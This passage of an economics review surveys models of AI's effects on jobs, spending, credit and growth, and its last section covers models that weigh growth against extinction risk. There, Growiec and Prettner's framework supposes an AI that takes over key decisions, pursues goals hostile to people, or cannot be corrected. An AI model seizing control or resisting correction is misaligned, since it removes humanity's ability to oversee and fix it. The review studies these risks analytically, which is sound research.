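AI's reach and use both follow logistic curves, which rise slowly, then faster, then level off. Each curve passes through the mid-2026 reading and the assumed 2030 value, so neither can jump or decline. Under the paper's formulas, AI takes part in about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.5 percent of the economy's work by mid-2027 in the three scenarios. The corresponding productivity gains since 2024 are about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 percent, which would be hard to tell apart in official statistics. Korinek and colleagues hope that a year or two of data will show which path the economy is on, but Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, notes that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

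The model has exactly one solution each month. As the rental price of capital rises, firms want less of it and savers offer more, so supply and demand meet at a single price. The economy therefore cannot jump between a good state and a bad one after a loss of confidence, as it can in some models with two solutions. The model also uses a smooth formula to match workers to vacancies, because the more common formula needs a cap that puts kinks into the simulated paths.

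The model also rules out runaway growth. AI raises GDP, and research spending rises with it because research receives a share of GDP that does not depend on AI. But new ideas accumulate slowly and get harder to find, so in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Those ideas do not improve AI, whose progress is set in advance. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves, but the model represents self-improvement only as larger inputs. More than one outside economist thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, and the paper describes its innovation effects as likely a lower bound.

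Output also has a ceiling because AI is limited to knowledge work. If AI did all of that work for free, capital were available at an unchanged price and everyone found work in the other occupations, then by the weak-links formula output would be 1/0.376², or about seven times its level without AI. The economy could not reach that ceiling by 2030, but the ceiling means that no choice of inputs can make income infinite, unlike in the growth models with automated research.

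The model's assumptions also guarantee that knowledge jobs decline in every scenario. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, when knowledge work gets cheaper, demand for it never rises enough to keep all the workers busy. Some of the outside economists questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, but these occupations cannot grow in the model.

The paths are also smooth because the scenarios leave out financial crises, catastrophes and the feedback from job losses to spending. The three scenarios are not assigned probabilities, so none of them is the tail of a distribution.

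### What the survey adds

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also said how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The researchers converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them, so respondents did not have to forecast GDP or unemployment themselves.

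The median result for 2030 is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6 percent. It is based on 3,259 people, because the calculation needs all five answers from the same person and the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030.

Respondents also disagree widely, which the median does not show. On a task that suits AI, about 30 percent expect it to save no time, while 49 percent expect it to cut the time at least in half. Similarly, 39 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent say it never will.

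The middle half of the results runs from 3 to 19 percent for the gain in GDP and from 4 to 6 percent for unemployment. These ranges leave out a quarter of the respondents at each end, including the roughly 10 percent whose views, according to Anthropic, match the extreme scenario. They also measure how much respondents disagree, not how uncertain the future is. Each person gave one answer to each question, so someone who expects modest change but sees a 5 percent chance of disaster looks the same in the data as someone who is certain of modest change.

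The Anthropic Institute narrowed the range further by using the same values for capital supply, wage adjustment, hiring speed and new tasks for all respondents, so no answer could produce the capital shortage that makes the average wage fall at an elasticity of 1. It also counted people who said that AI makes work slower as expecting no effect, reasoning that firms could stop using it.

The closeness to the substantial scenario depends on how the survey answers are converted into inputs. Knowledge workers expected AI to be able to handle tasks that fill 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. The first figure would mean that AI can affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, which is below the modest scenario, and the second would mean 44 percent. People may underestimate how easily AI could do their own jobs, but they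 also know those jobs better than they know contract law or bookkeeping.

### How workers adjusted to earlier shocks

AI has not yet displaced enough people to show how quickly they find new work, so the closest evidence comes from earlier job losses. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that between 1990 and 2007, US regions whose industries competed with Chinese imports had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force, and that government benefit payments there rose sharply. Korinek and colleagues cite this as evidence that compensation on the scale the extreme scenario would require mostly does not happen on its own.

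The model differs from that experience in two ways. It has a single national labour market, so a former office worker in one state can fill a vacancy in any other. It also keeps every displaced worker in the labour force, although many people in the regions exposed to Chinese competition gave up looking for work. Letting workers leave the labour force would lower the model's unemployment rate without making anyone better off.

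A later study by Acemoglu, Autor and others estimated that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. In the substantial scenario, about 4 million people (2.5 percent of workers) have to leave knowledge work in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues describe a shift of this size as costly but within what the US labour market has absorbed before. That may be true of the total number, particularly if the losses are spread across the country and happen mostly through quits. But Chinese competition eliminated fewer jobs and still did lasting harm in the places where the losses were concentrated.

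The model's most optimistic assumption about people who find new work is that a knowledge worker who moves to the other group immediately earns that group's wage, with no pay cut for lost experience. In the extreme scenario, that wage is 51 percent higher than the wage in knowledge work by 2030, so a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician earns more than one who kept the old job. Korinek and colleagues themselves cite studies in which displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. In the best-known study, by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania suffered long-term earnings losses averaging 25 percent a year.

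These losses are also larger when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose 1.4 years of earlier earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9 percent, yet the model includes no lasting loss of earnings for anyone who finds a job.

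Some historical evidence suggests that the model exaggerates unemployment. In the past, much of the shift between occupations came from older workers retiring and younger ones choosing different careers, so fewer people had to switch mid-career. In the model, new entrants join each group in proportion to its size, whatever its prospects. Young people who saw office jobs disappearing would probably train for something else, which would reduce the number of unemployed knowledge workers.

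The model's smooth curves fit the timing of past job losses less well. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of the decline in US middle-skill jobs, such as clerical and factory work, occurred during recessions. Firms seem to postpone such cuts in good years and make them together in bad ones. If the whole fall in knowledge jobs in the substantial scenario came in a single recession year, about 2.3 percent of the labour force would start looking for work that year, when other employers were hiring least. In the model, the same job losses take three and a half years and raise unemployment by only 0.8 percentage points.

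## Models in which job losses reduce spending and strain credit

The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out the loop in which people who lose their jobs spend less and the businesses that sold to them then cut jobs too. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, drew wide attention to this loop with a fictional memo dated June 2028 that looked back on an economic collapse. Citrini described the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" in its opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints.

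In Citrini Research's scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. According to Fortune (2026), displaced professionals then take gig work, which lowers wages there too, and borrowers with excellent credit records can no longer afford their mortgages, in a US market worth $13 trillion. Software companies default on loans because their customers use AI to write their own software. The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes life insurers as a further link, because they have invested in such loans. By June 2028 the S&P 500 has fallen 38 percent from its 2026 high, according to Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026).

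Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that "a self-published work of fiction" had helped to push down share prices that week. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. Less than three weeks after the memo, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), by Chen, who works in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, put much the same chain of events into equations. Chen also calls the result a stress test, not a forecast.

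### The feedback multiplier

Suppose that each dollar of lost income causes a further loss of f dollars. That loss causes another of f², and so on, and the total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

As with the job losses at the start of the report, the total loss is twice the original loss if f is 0.5 and ten times the original if f is 0.9. Raising f from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total, so small errors in f matter most when f is high.

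This formula requires an initial loss, but automation transfers income rather than destroying it. When software replaces a worker, the money that paid the wages goes to the owners of the firm, the software or the computers. Spending falls only if those owners spend less of it than the worker did.

The table follows one dollar of wages that a firm saves by automating. Workers spend 85 cents of each dollar of income, as in Chen. Any fall in sales reduces the incomes of workers and owners in the ratio 56 to 44, based on Chen's starting labour share of 56 percent. Prices and interest rates stay the same.

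| What happens to the money | First fall in spending | f | Total fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners spend 15 cents | $0.70 | 0.54 | $1.53 |
| Owners spend 35 cents | $0.50 | 0.63 | $1.35 |
| Owners spend 35 cents, and the government borrows to replace 30 percent of all lost income | $0.25 | 0.44 | $0.44 |
| Owners spend or invest 85 cents | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

In the last row, f is high enough to multiply a loss almost sevenfold, but no loss occurs. Chen uses 15 cents for owners because the model's equation makes the two spending rates add up to 1. Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents and acknowledges that using 15 cents strengthens the feedback.

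### From lost wages to faster automation

Chen adds a second loop, in which weak sales make firms automate faster. Each year the labour share s changes by

−d × r − β × π + ρ

Here d is the fraction of AI-capable tasks that firms have given to AI, which follows an S-shaped curve up to 0.8. The direct replacement of labour income, r, rises with g, the yearly growth of AI capability. The shortfall π is the fraction by which total demand falls below what firms expected, and β, which Chen sets at 0.3, measures how strongly firms automate in response. The term ρ is the amount that new tasks for people add back.

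Consumption then follows from the labour share:

C = (0.85 × s + 0.15 × (1 − s)) × Y

where Y is output. Each percentage point that workers lose lowers consumption by 0.7 percent of output. If demand is 10 percent below what firms expected, their response takes a further 3 points a year off the labour share, which lowers consumption again.

Chen runs three scenarios for capability growth. The middle columns of the table are calculated from Chen's parameter values at the start of a run, assuming that adoption has reached its ceiling and that replacement rises in proportion to g. They leave out the feedback.

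| Scenario | Growth of AI capability | Labour share lost to AI per year | Labour share regained through new tasks per year | Consumption after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | No crisis |
| Rapid | 20% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points | 5 to 12% lower |
| Extreme | 40% | 4.8 points | 0.5 points | 15 to 30% lower |

In the baseline, new tasks almost make up for the lost ones, as Chen says they have historically. In the rapid scenario, they make up for about a fifth of the loss at first. Early on, the scenarios differ more because of this gap than because of the feedback, since π is zero until demand falls short of firms' expectations.

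The feedback also depends on weak demand continuing to surprise firms. Once they expect it, π returns to zero and the extra automation stops. If firms never revised their expectations, and investment and public spending stayed fixed, the fall in the labour share would compound at about 21 percent a year (0.3 × 0.7), however slowly AI improved. Chen gives no rule for how firms form expectations, so the equations do not determine which case applies.

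### The threshold for a runaway spiral

Chen distinguishes a stable decline, after which the labour share settles at a lower level, from an explosive one, in which it reaches zero in a finite time. The explosive case begins when capability growth exceeds

g* = ((1 − β × c) / (β × c)) × r′ × (1 + ρ / (d × r′))

where c is workers' spending rate of 0.85 and r′, set at 0.15, is how strongly replacement responds to capability growth. New tasks raise the threshold.

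With Chen's parameter values, the threshold is about 44 percent a year without new tasks and 46 percent with them. Even the extreme scenario, at 40 percent, should therefore stabilise, although Chen presents it as explosive. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.5 would lower the threshold to about 20 percent, the growth rate in the rapid scenario. Chen chose β to match the speed at which the labour share fell in past episodes of automation, but those episodes are weak evidence about how firms would behave in a slump caused by AI.

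The formula is doubtful. It gives a higher threshold when firms replace workers more readily, the opposite of what one would expect. The proof in the main text doesn't lead to this formula, and in that proof a stronger demand feedback makes the economy more stable. AI capability also has no agreed unit. Benchmark scores, the length of tasks that AI can finish and the efficiency of algorithms all grow at different rates, so nobody can yet say which side of a threshold the economy is on.

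### The size of the contraction

In Chen's rapid scenario, consumption falls by 12 percent over ten years, or 1.3 percent a year. That is a slower decline than in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when US consumption fell by 5.0 percent in a year and a half. But the total fall is larger, and the harm would last and would come in place of a decade of growth.

Chen gets large effects partly because AI threatens well-paid work. The top fifth of US earners account for about 59 percent of consumption (estimates run from 47 to 65 percent), so a 10 percent cut in their income would lower total consumption by 5.9 percent if they cut spending in proportion. Many of them have savings and could cut back less, at least for a while.

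Chen also drew all the parameters at random 2,000 times. In the median draw, new tasks absorb the displaced work and there is no crisis, but in about 14 percent of draws demand falls short by more than 30 percent. Chen calls this a fat tail. The 14 percent is the share of draws from the chosen ranges that produce a crisis, not the probability of one, so Chen's comparison with the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade is misleading. Still, a run with only central values would have missed this outcome.

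Public transfers can prevent the contraction in the model if they keep pace with the fall in the labour share. In the rapid scenario, transfers of 10 percent of output that arrive within half a year keep the labour share above 40 percent. With transfers of 3 percent that arrive after more than two years, the labour share falls by more than 40 percent. Chen estimates that central banks can act within half a year and that existing unemployment insurance can take effect almost at once, while new transfer programmes take one to three years and retraining takes three to ten. The 10 percent transfer is close to the 9 percent of GDP that would compensate knowledge workers in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

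The evidence that the process has begun is weak. Chen finds that, across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in groups more exposed to AI. But the same pattern existed between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the change between the two periods is not statistically significant. Employment growth has no clear relation to exposure.

### From lost wages to bad loans

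In Chen's model, a borrower's chance of default depends on the ratio of their income to their debt payments. It equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −ln(ratio) / 0.2, where 0.2 measures how much incomes fluctuate. A borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments has a 2 percent chance of default. Losing 20 percent of that income raises the chance to 18 percent, and losing 30 percent raises it to 40 percent.

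Because the risk rises so steeply, the number of defaults depends on how the losses are spread. If every such borrower lost 3 percent of income, about 3 percent would default. If a tenth of them lost 30 percent and the rest lost nothing, the average loss would be the same, but 6 percent would default. Many of the earlier models use an average household, which hides this difference.

Chen lists three conditions under which these defaults could become a crisis: the income losses must last, they must hit many borrowers at once, and the borrowers must be unable to refinance. The last condition depends more on interest rates and house prices than on AI. If the losses are concentrated in a few cities, the damage may not spread. House prices fell 40 percent in Detroit in the 2000s and 30 percent in Houston in the 1980s, and Chen notes that such shocks can do severe local damage without causing a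 national crisis.

In Chen's model, loan defaults do not make banks lend less, and lower lending does not reduce spending or jobs, so the simulated contraction contains no financial crisis. Adding these links would make the spiral stronger.

US banks could probably absorb a large shock to employment. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2026), the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test assumed 10 percent unemployment and a 30 percent fall in house prices. In this scenario, the 32 banks lost $708 billion on loans, and all of them stayed above their minimum capital. But the test did not assume permanent income losses among the best-paid borrowers. Much of the lending to software companies also comes from private credit funds, not banks. Chen adds that high debts and unreliable valuations made these funds fragile before AI threatened their borrowers.

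### Why firms may automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition leads firms to make layoffs they might otherwise avoid because of the harm to their own sales. In its illustrative example, an industry has seven identical firms, and AI cuts the cost of a task from a dollar to 30 cents. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income and would have spent half of the lost income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry 35 cents in sales. The firm that automates the task saves 70 cents and bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or 5 cents.

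Each additional task costs more to automate than the last. A single firm keeps automating until that extra cost reaches 65 cents (the 70 cents saved minus its own 5 cents of lost sales), which in the example happens at 65 percent of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all 35 cents of lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

The extra automation hurts both firms and workers. At 35 percent automation, each firm's profit is higher than without automation by 6.1 percent of its original wage bill, but at 65 percent it is higher by only 1.6 percent. Workers' income falls by about 25 percent at the lower level of automation and 46 percent at the higher. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up its own savings.

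Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax of 30 cents on each automated task would bring the firms back to 35 percent automation. A universal basic income would help workers but leave automation unchanged, because it adds the same amount to demand however much any one firm automates. A tax on profits would not change the firms' best choice either.

The 30-percentage-point gap between the two automation rates depends on workers spending half of their income on the industry that employs them. At a more ordinary 5 percent, it shrinks to 3 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one reduce sales in all the others. That is a reason to apply the model to the whole economy, but owners' spending also matters more there. In the seven-firm example, if owners spend half of their profits on the industry's products, each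 firm automates 61 percent of tasks instead of 65, still far above 35. The gap disappears only if they spend all of their profits there.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) find excessive automation even without a shortage of demand. In their model, displaced workers move to new jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough to get by until then. Firms automate without accounting for the income these workers lose in the early years, when they need it most. A government that cares only about efficiency would slow automation considerably, raising welfare by 4 percent. Beraja and Zorzi find that the gain remains large even with generous social insurance.

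Neither model contains a spiral. In both, automation goes too far and then stops, so they support slowing it down without predicting a collapse.

### What could stop a spiral

National accounts count output as the sum of what people, firms, governments and foreigners buy. Chen uses the term Ghost GDP for output that keeps rising while consumption falls. For this to happen, firms, governments or foreigners must buy more. Otherwise output falls too, along with the profits from automation. Chen includes investment and public spending in total demand but gives no equation for investment.

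Investment is therefore the most important gap in Chen's model. In the Anthropic Institute's model, all income that owners do not consume is invested in machines and buildings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data centres and energy projects as a source of well-paid jobs. A spiral can occur only if owners save more than firms want to invest and interest rates cannot close the difference.

Central banks would normally offset the fall in spending by cutting interest rates. Chen considers this necessary but insufficient, because cheaper credit doesn't create new tasks or restore workers' share of income. But supporting total spending is enough to stop the spiral, even if workers' share stays low. Rates can fall only to about zero, so the room to cut depends on where they start. If investors expect AI to speed up growth, rates may already be high, which would leave more room.

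Cheaper goods could also offset lower pay. If a worker's pay and all prices both fall by 10 percent, the worker can buy as much as before. Chen accepts this but expects a smaller effect if firms keep the savings as profit, or if households spend mostly on things AI does not make cheaper, such as housing and health care. Mortgage payments do not fall with prices, so a payment that took 30 percent of the worker's income would take about 33 percent after the pay cut. Cheaper goods therefore do less to protect lenders than to protect spending.

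Lower wages should slow automation by making people cheaper to employ. In the model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, falling wages reduce excessive automation but do not end it until they are almost as low as the cost of AI, when workers have little left to spend. This argument holds for workers' spending but leaves out what owners do with the money they no longer pay in wages.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much of their gains owners spend or invest, how quickly prices fall, and how much lost income displaced workers recover and how soon. Economists can partly measure these quantities, but there is hardly any direct evidence on β. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. They acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this pattern to appear.

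### Official stress scenarios

In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund held a workshop on two five-year scenarios, both of which assumed rapid progress in AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline in which regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organizations hold back adoption, and a "runaway diffusion" scenario in which automation spreads quickly and most job losses come early. It warns that governments could lose revenue from taxes on work just as social spending has to rise. If interest rates rose in anticipation of growth, public debt would also cost more. Both effects would weaken the transfers meant to stop a spiral of job losses and falling spending.

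The Bank of England has come closest to testing the spiral of job losses, reduced spending and strained credit. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported in March that the bank planned to simulate an AI shock with large job losses and might add the resulting loan defaults to its regular bank stress tests. In April the bank told members of parliament that it was already running simulations focused on herding in financial markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

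The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario*, published in June, tests a different danger, a deep global recession caused by a breakdown in trade, a shortage of computer hardware and rising energy prices. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* reports that UK output falls by 4 percent, unemployment reaches 7.5 percent and interest rates rise to 7 percent. AI does harm in this scenario because more expensive hardware and energy keep its productivity gains below expectations.

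The S&P 500 falls by about 35 percent in this scenario, almost as much as in Citrini's memo, and private credit comes under strain in both. The test may therefore show whether lenders could survive losses of that size, but it cannot show how they would fare in a spiral of deficient demand, with low inflation and a central bank cutting rates. In October 2026 the Bank of England was still considering a stress test of AI's effects on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

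## Models of growth with a risk of human extinction

The models of growth, wages, job losses and loan defaults in the previous sections do not include human extinction. Extinction is easy to add because consumption stops afterwards. A modeller needs the probability that wellbeing drops permanently to zero and an estimate of how much people value being alive.

### How long to use a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), Jones asks how long people should use an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g, which Jones sets at 10 percent, and carries a chance h of human extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. After T years' worth of use, consumption is e^(g × T) times its starting level, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−h × T).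 If humanity survives, consumption stays at that level forever.

One more year of use adds a fraction g to consumption and has a chance h of ending everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worthwhile as long as h × v is smaller than g, so people should stop when

v = g / h

Economists value the life of a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in the earlier models. If today's consumption is 1 and later consumption is c, v is 6 + ln c when η is 1 (log utility), 7c − 1 when η is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when η is 3.

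With a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, people should use the AI until v reaches 10.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2 percent, g / h is 5, which is below today's v, so people should never switch the AI on at any of these levels of risk aversion. Under log utility, doubling the yearly risk reduces the recommended use of the AI from 40 years to none.

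Log utility also has the odd result that people accept a higher total risk of extinction when the AI is safer. If the yearly risk is 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, they use the AI for 140 years and run a 50 percent risk of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk they accept approaches 63 percent, because they use the AI for so long.

Poor people would also accept more risk than rich people. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent.

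### The largest acceptable one-off risk

Suppose instead that the whole danger comes at the moment people switch the AI on, and that the survivors become enormously rich. With risk aversion of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Accepting a one-off extinction risk p makes sense only if

(1 − p) × 7 > 6

which means that p has to be below 1/7, or about 14 percent. With risk aversion of 3, wellbeing can rise only from 6 to 6.5, and the limit is 1/13, or about 8 percent. Under log utility, wellbeing is 6 + ln c and has no maximum. Making people a thousand times richer raises it to 12.9, which would justify a risk of about 53.5 percent, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

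These limits assume that consumption would stay constant without AI. Jones instead assumes that it would grow by 2 percent a year, so people would get much of the way to maximum utility anyway. That cuts the limit from 14 to 7.1 percent when risk aversion is 2, and from 8 to 2.6 percent when it is 3. The table gives his limits for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year and for one that makes consumption infinite at once.

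| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies only slightly more extinction risk than 10 percent growth does. Longer lives make a much larger difference. In the last two columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Jones points out that this benefit is "in the same units" as the extinction risk, so it does not lose value as people get richer. By a rough calculation from his figures, people would accept a risk of about 25 percent for the medical gain alone, even if AI added nothing to growth. The gain lowers the discount rate on future wellbeing from 2 percent a year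 (1 percent for impatience, net of births, and 1 percent for deaths) to 1.5 percent, which makes that wellbeing worth a third more.

However, this comparison overstates AI's benefit because it holds the death rate without AI at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate 50 years later than AI, the acceptable risk based on the medical gain alone would fall from 25 to about 16 percent.

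Jones also leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer, but the same equations can give a rough estimate of the value of waiting. With risk aversion of 2 and an AI that makes consumption infinite, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it would cut the extinction risk from 5 percent to about 3.2 percent or less. People would give up little wellbeing during those ten years.

### A lower tolerance for risk

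Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much stricter limits with a similar method. The term in the title is shorthand for the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. They build it from four separate probabilities:

- p₁, that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people
- p₂, that such an AI takes over the most important decisions
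- p₃, that its goals then conflict with human flourishing
- p₄, that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be wrong

The probability of catastrophe is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives a 19 percent chance of catastrophe. Setting p₁ to 1, p₂ to 0.8 and the other two to 0.1 gives 15 percent, but the chance of a takeover that ends well rises from 6 to 65 percent. The chance of catastrophe alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the gamble is worthwhile.

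Growiec and Prettner describe several ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI may not care about people at all. Its goal may omit something people need, such as fresh water, or include something that kills them. Side effects of very fast growth may build up unnoticed. The AI may also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

They assume that the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover, because slow human decisions hold everything else back, and by up to 40 percent a year after one. Fast growth is therefore possible only with a takeover. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, by contrast, output grows by 18 percent a year without any loss of control. If growth like that were possible with people in charge, there would be much less reason to accept a takeover.

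Their preferred case has risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent after the takeover. A planner acting for everyone would accept the following:

- a one-off extinction risk at the moment of takeover only if it is below 0.28 percent
- certain extinction later only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover
- a 1.2 percent chance that the AI cannot be corrected and kills everyone after 50 years, if the immediate risk is only 0.003 percent
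- no takeover at all if the yearly extinction risk rises with the logarithm of consumption

Under log utility, the same planner would accept a one-off risk of 45 percent. With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001 percent, compared with Jones's limit of 4.9 percent for the same risk aversion and growth of 10 percent.

Most of this gap comes from the value of a year of life. Jones sets it at 6 years of consumption, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner set it indirectly, by measuring consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive and assigning zero wellbeing to anyone at that minimum. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The table shows their 0.28 percent recalculated with smaller multiples and everything else unchanged.

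| Consumption today, as a multiple of the minimum | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable one-off risk |
|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 430 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 18 | 6% |
| 16 | 6 | 16% |

With Jones's value of life, the planner in their model would accept a risk more than 50 times as large. If the average person consumes $47,000 a year, their ratio of average consumption to the survival minimum implies a minimum of one dollar a year, which is hard to defend. The conclusion that people should accept almost no risk therefore depends on a choice of scale, although the highest acceptable risk is still much higher with log utility than with risk aversion of 1.5.

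Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that in this kind of formula a single number, η, determines both how people feel about getting richer over time and how they feel about risking extinction. Nobody knows whether the two attitudes are linked.

### Spending to reduce the risk

A society may be unable to stop AI development but able to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

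He also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to fight a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At that rate, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, roughly an eighth of what the $10 million figure implies. Covid mainly killed older people, who had fewer years to lose, which may explain part of the difference.

In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even if people give no weight to future generations. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, in the newsletter Klement on Investing, reports higher figures from Jones's paper. The figure is 5.9 percent of GDP if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

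Growiec and Prettner find far larger sums. With log utility, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of extinction at takeover. Because the economy grows by 30 percent a year, consumption would return to the level it had before the sacrifice in about seven years. They find such sums only for log utility, because with higher risk aversion their planner would either refuse the AI or give up almost everything.

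Even if p₃ and p₄ are both 1 percent, people would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year. Growiec and Prettner compare this with an estimated $50 million spent worldwide in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". Current spending is so low that they would still find underinvestment after large changes in their numbers. But their calculation assumes that the money buys complete safety. If nobody knows how to reduce the risk, people's willingness to pay for safety does not show how much a government should spend, as Nordhaus argued about asteroids that nobody could deflect. Jones's version gives better guidance here because it varies how effective the spending is.

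### Adopting the technology gradually

Jones treats the choice as a single decision, but a society can also start with a few uses and watch what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses. If it does, the harm in each sector grows with the technology's power, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

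Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, the odds μ / (1 − μ) fall at the rate λ. The sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow slowly and then faster as the risk falls.

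An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between growth and danger in the model. Suppose that the new technology would raise a sector's output by 20 percent today, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and people discount the future at 5 percent a year. There is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. It would do harm worth twice the sector's output, with an even chance that the sector could not switch back. The sector should switch after about 10 years if the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, and after about 13 years if it improves by 4 percent.

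In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the faster a technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, which they acknowledge may seem surprising. The potentially irreversible harm grows as the technology improves, while waiting a few years gives up little compared with the later gains. Companies would adopt it too soon on their own because they bear only part of the harm. A tax on using the technology, set separately for each sector, could correct this, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could help when such taxes are not feasible.

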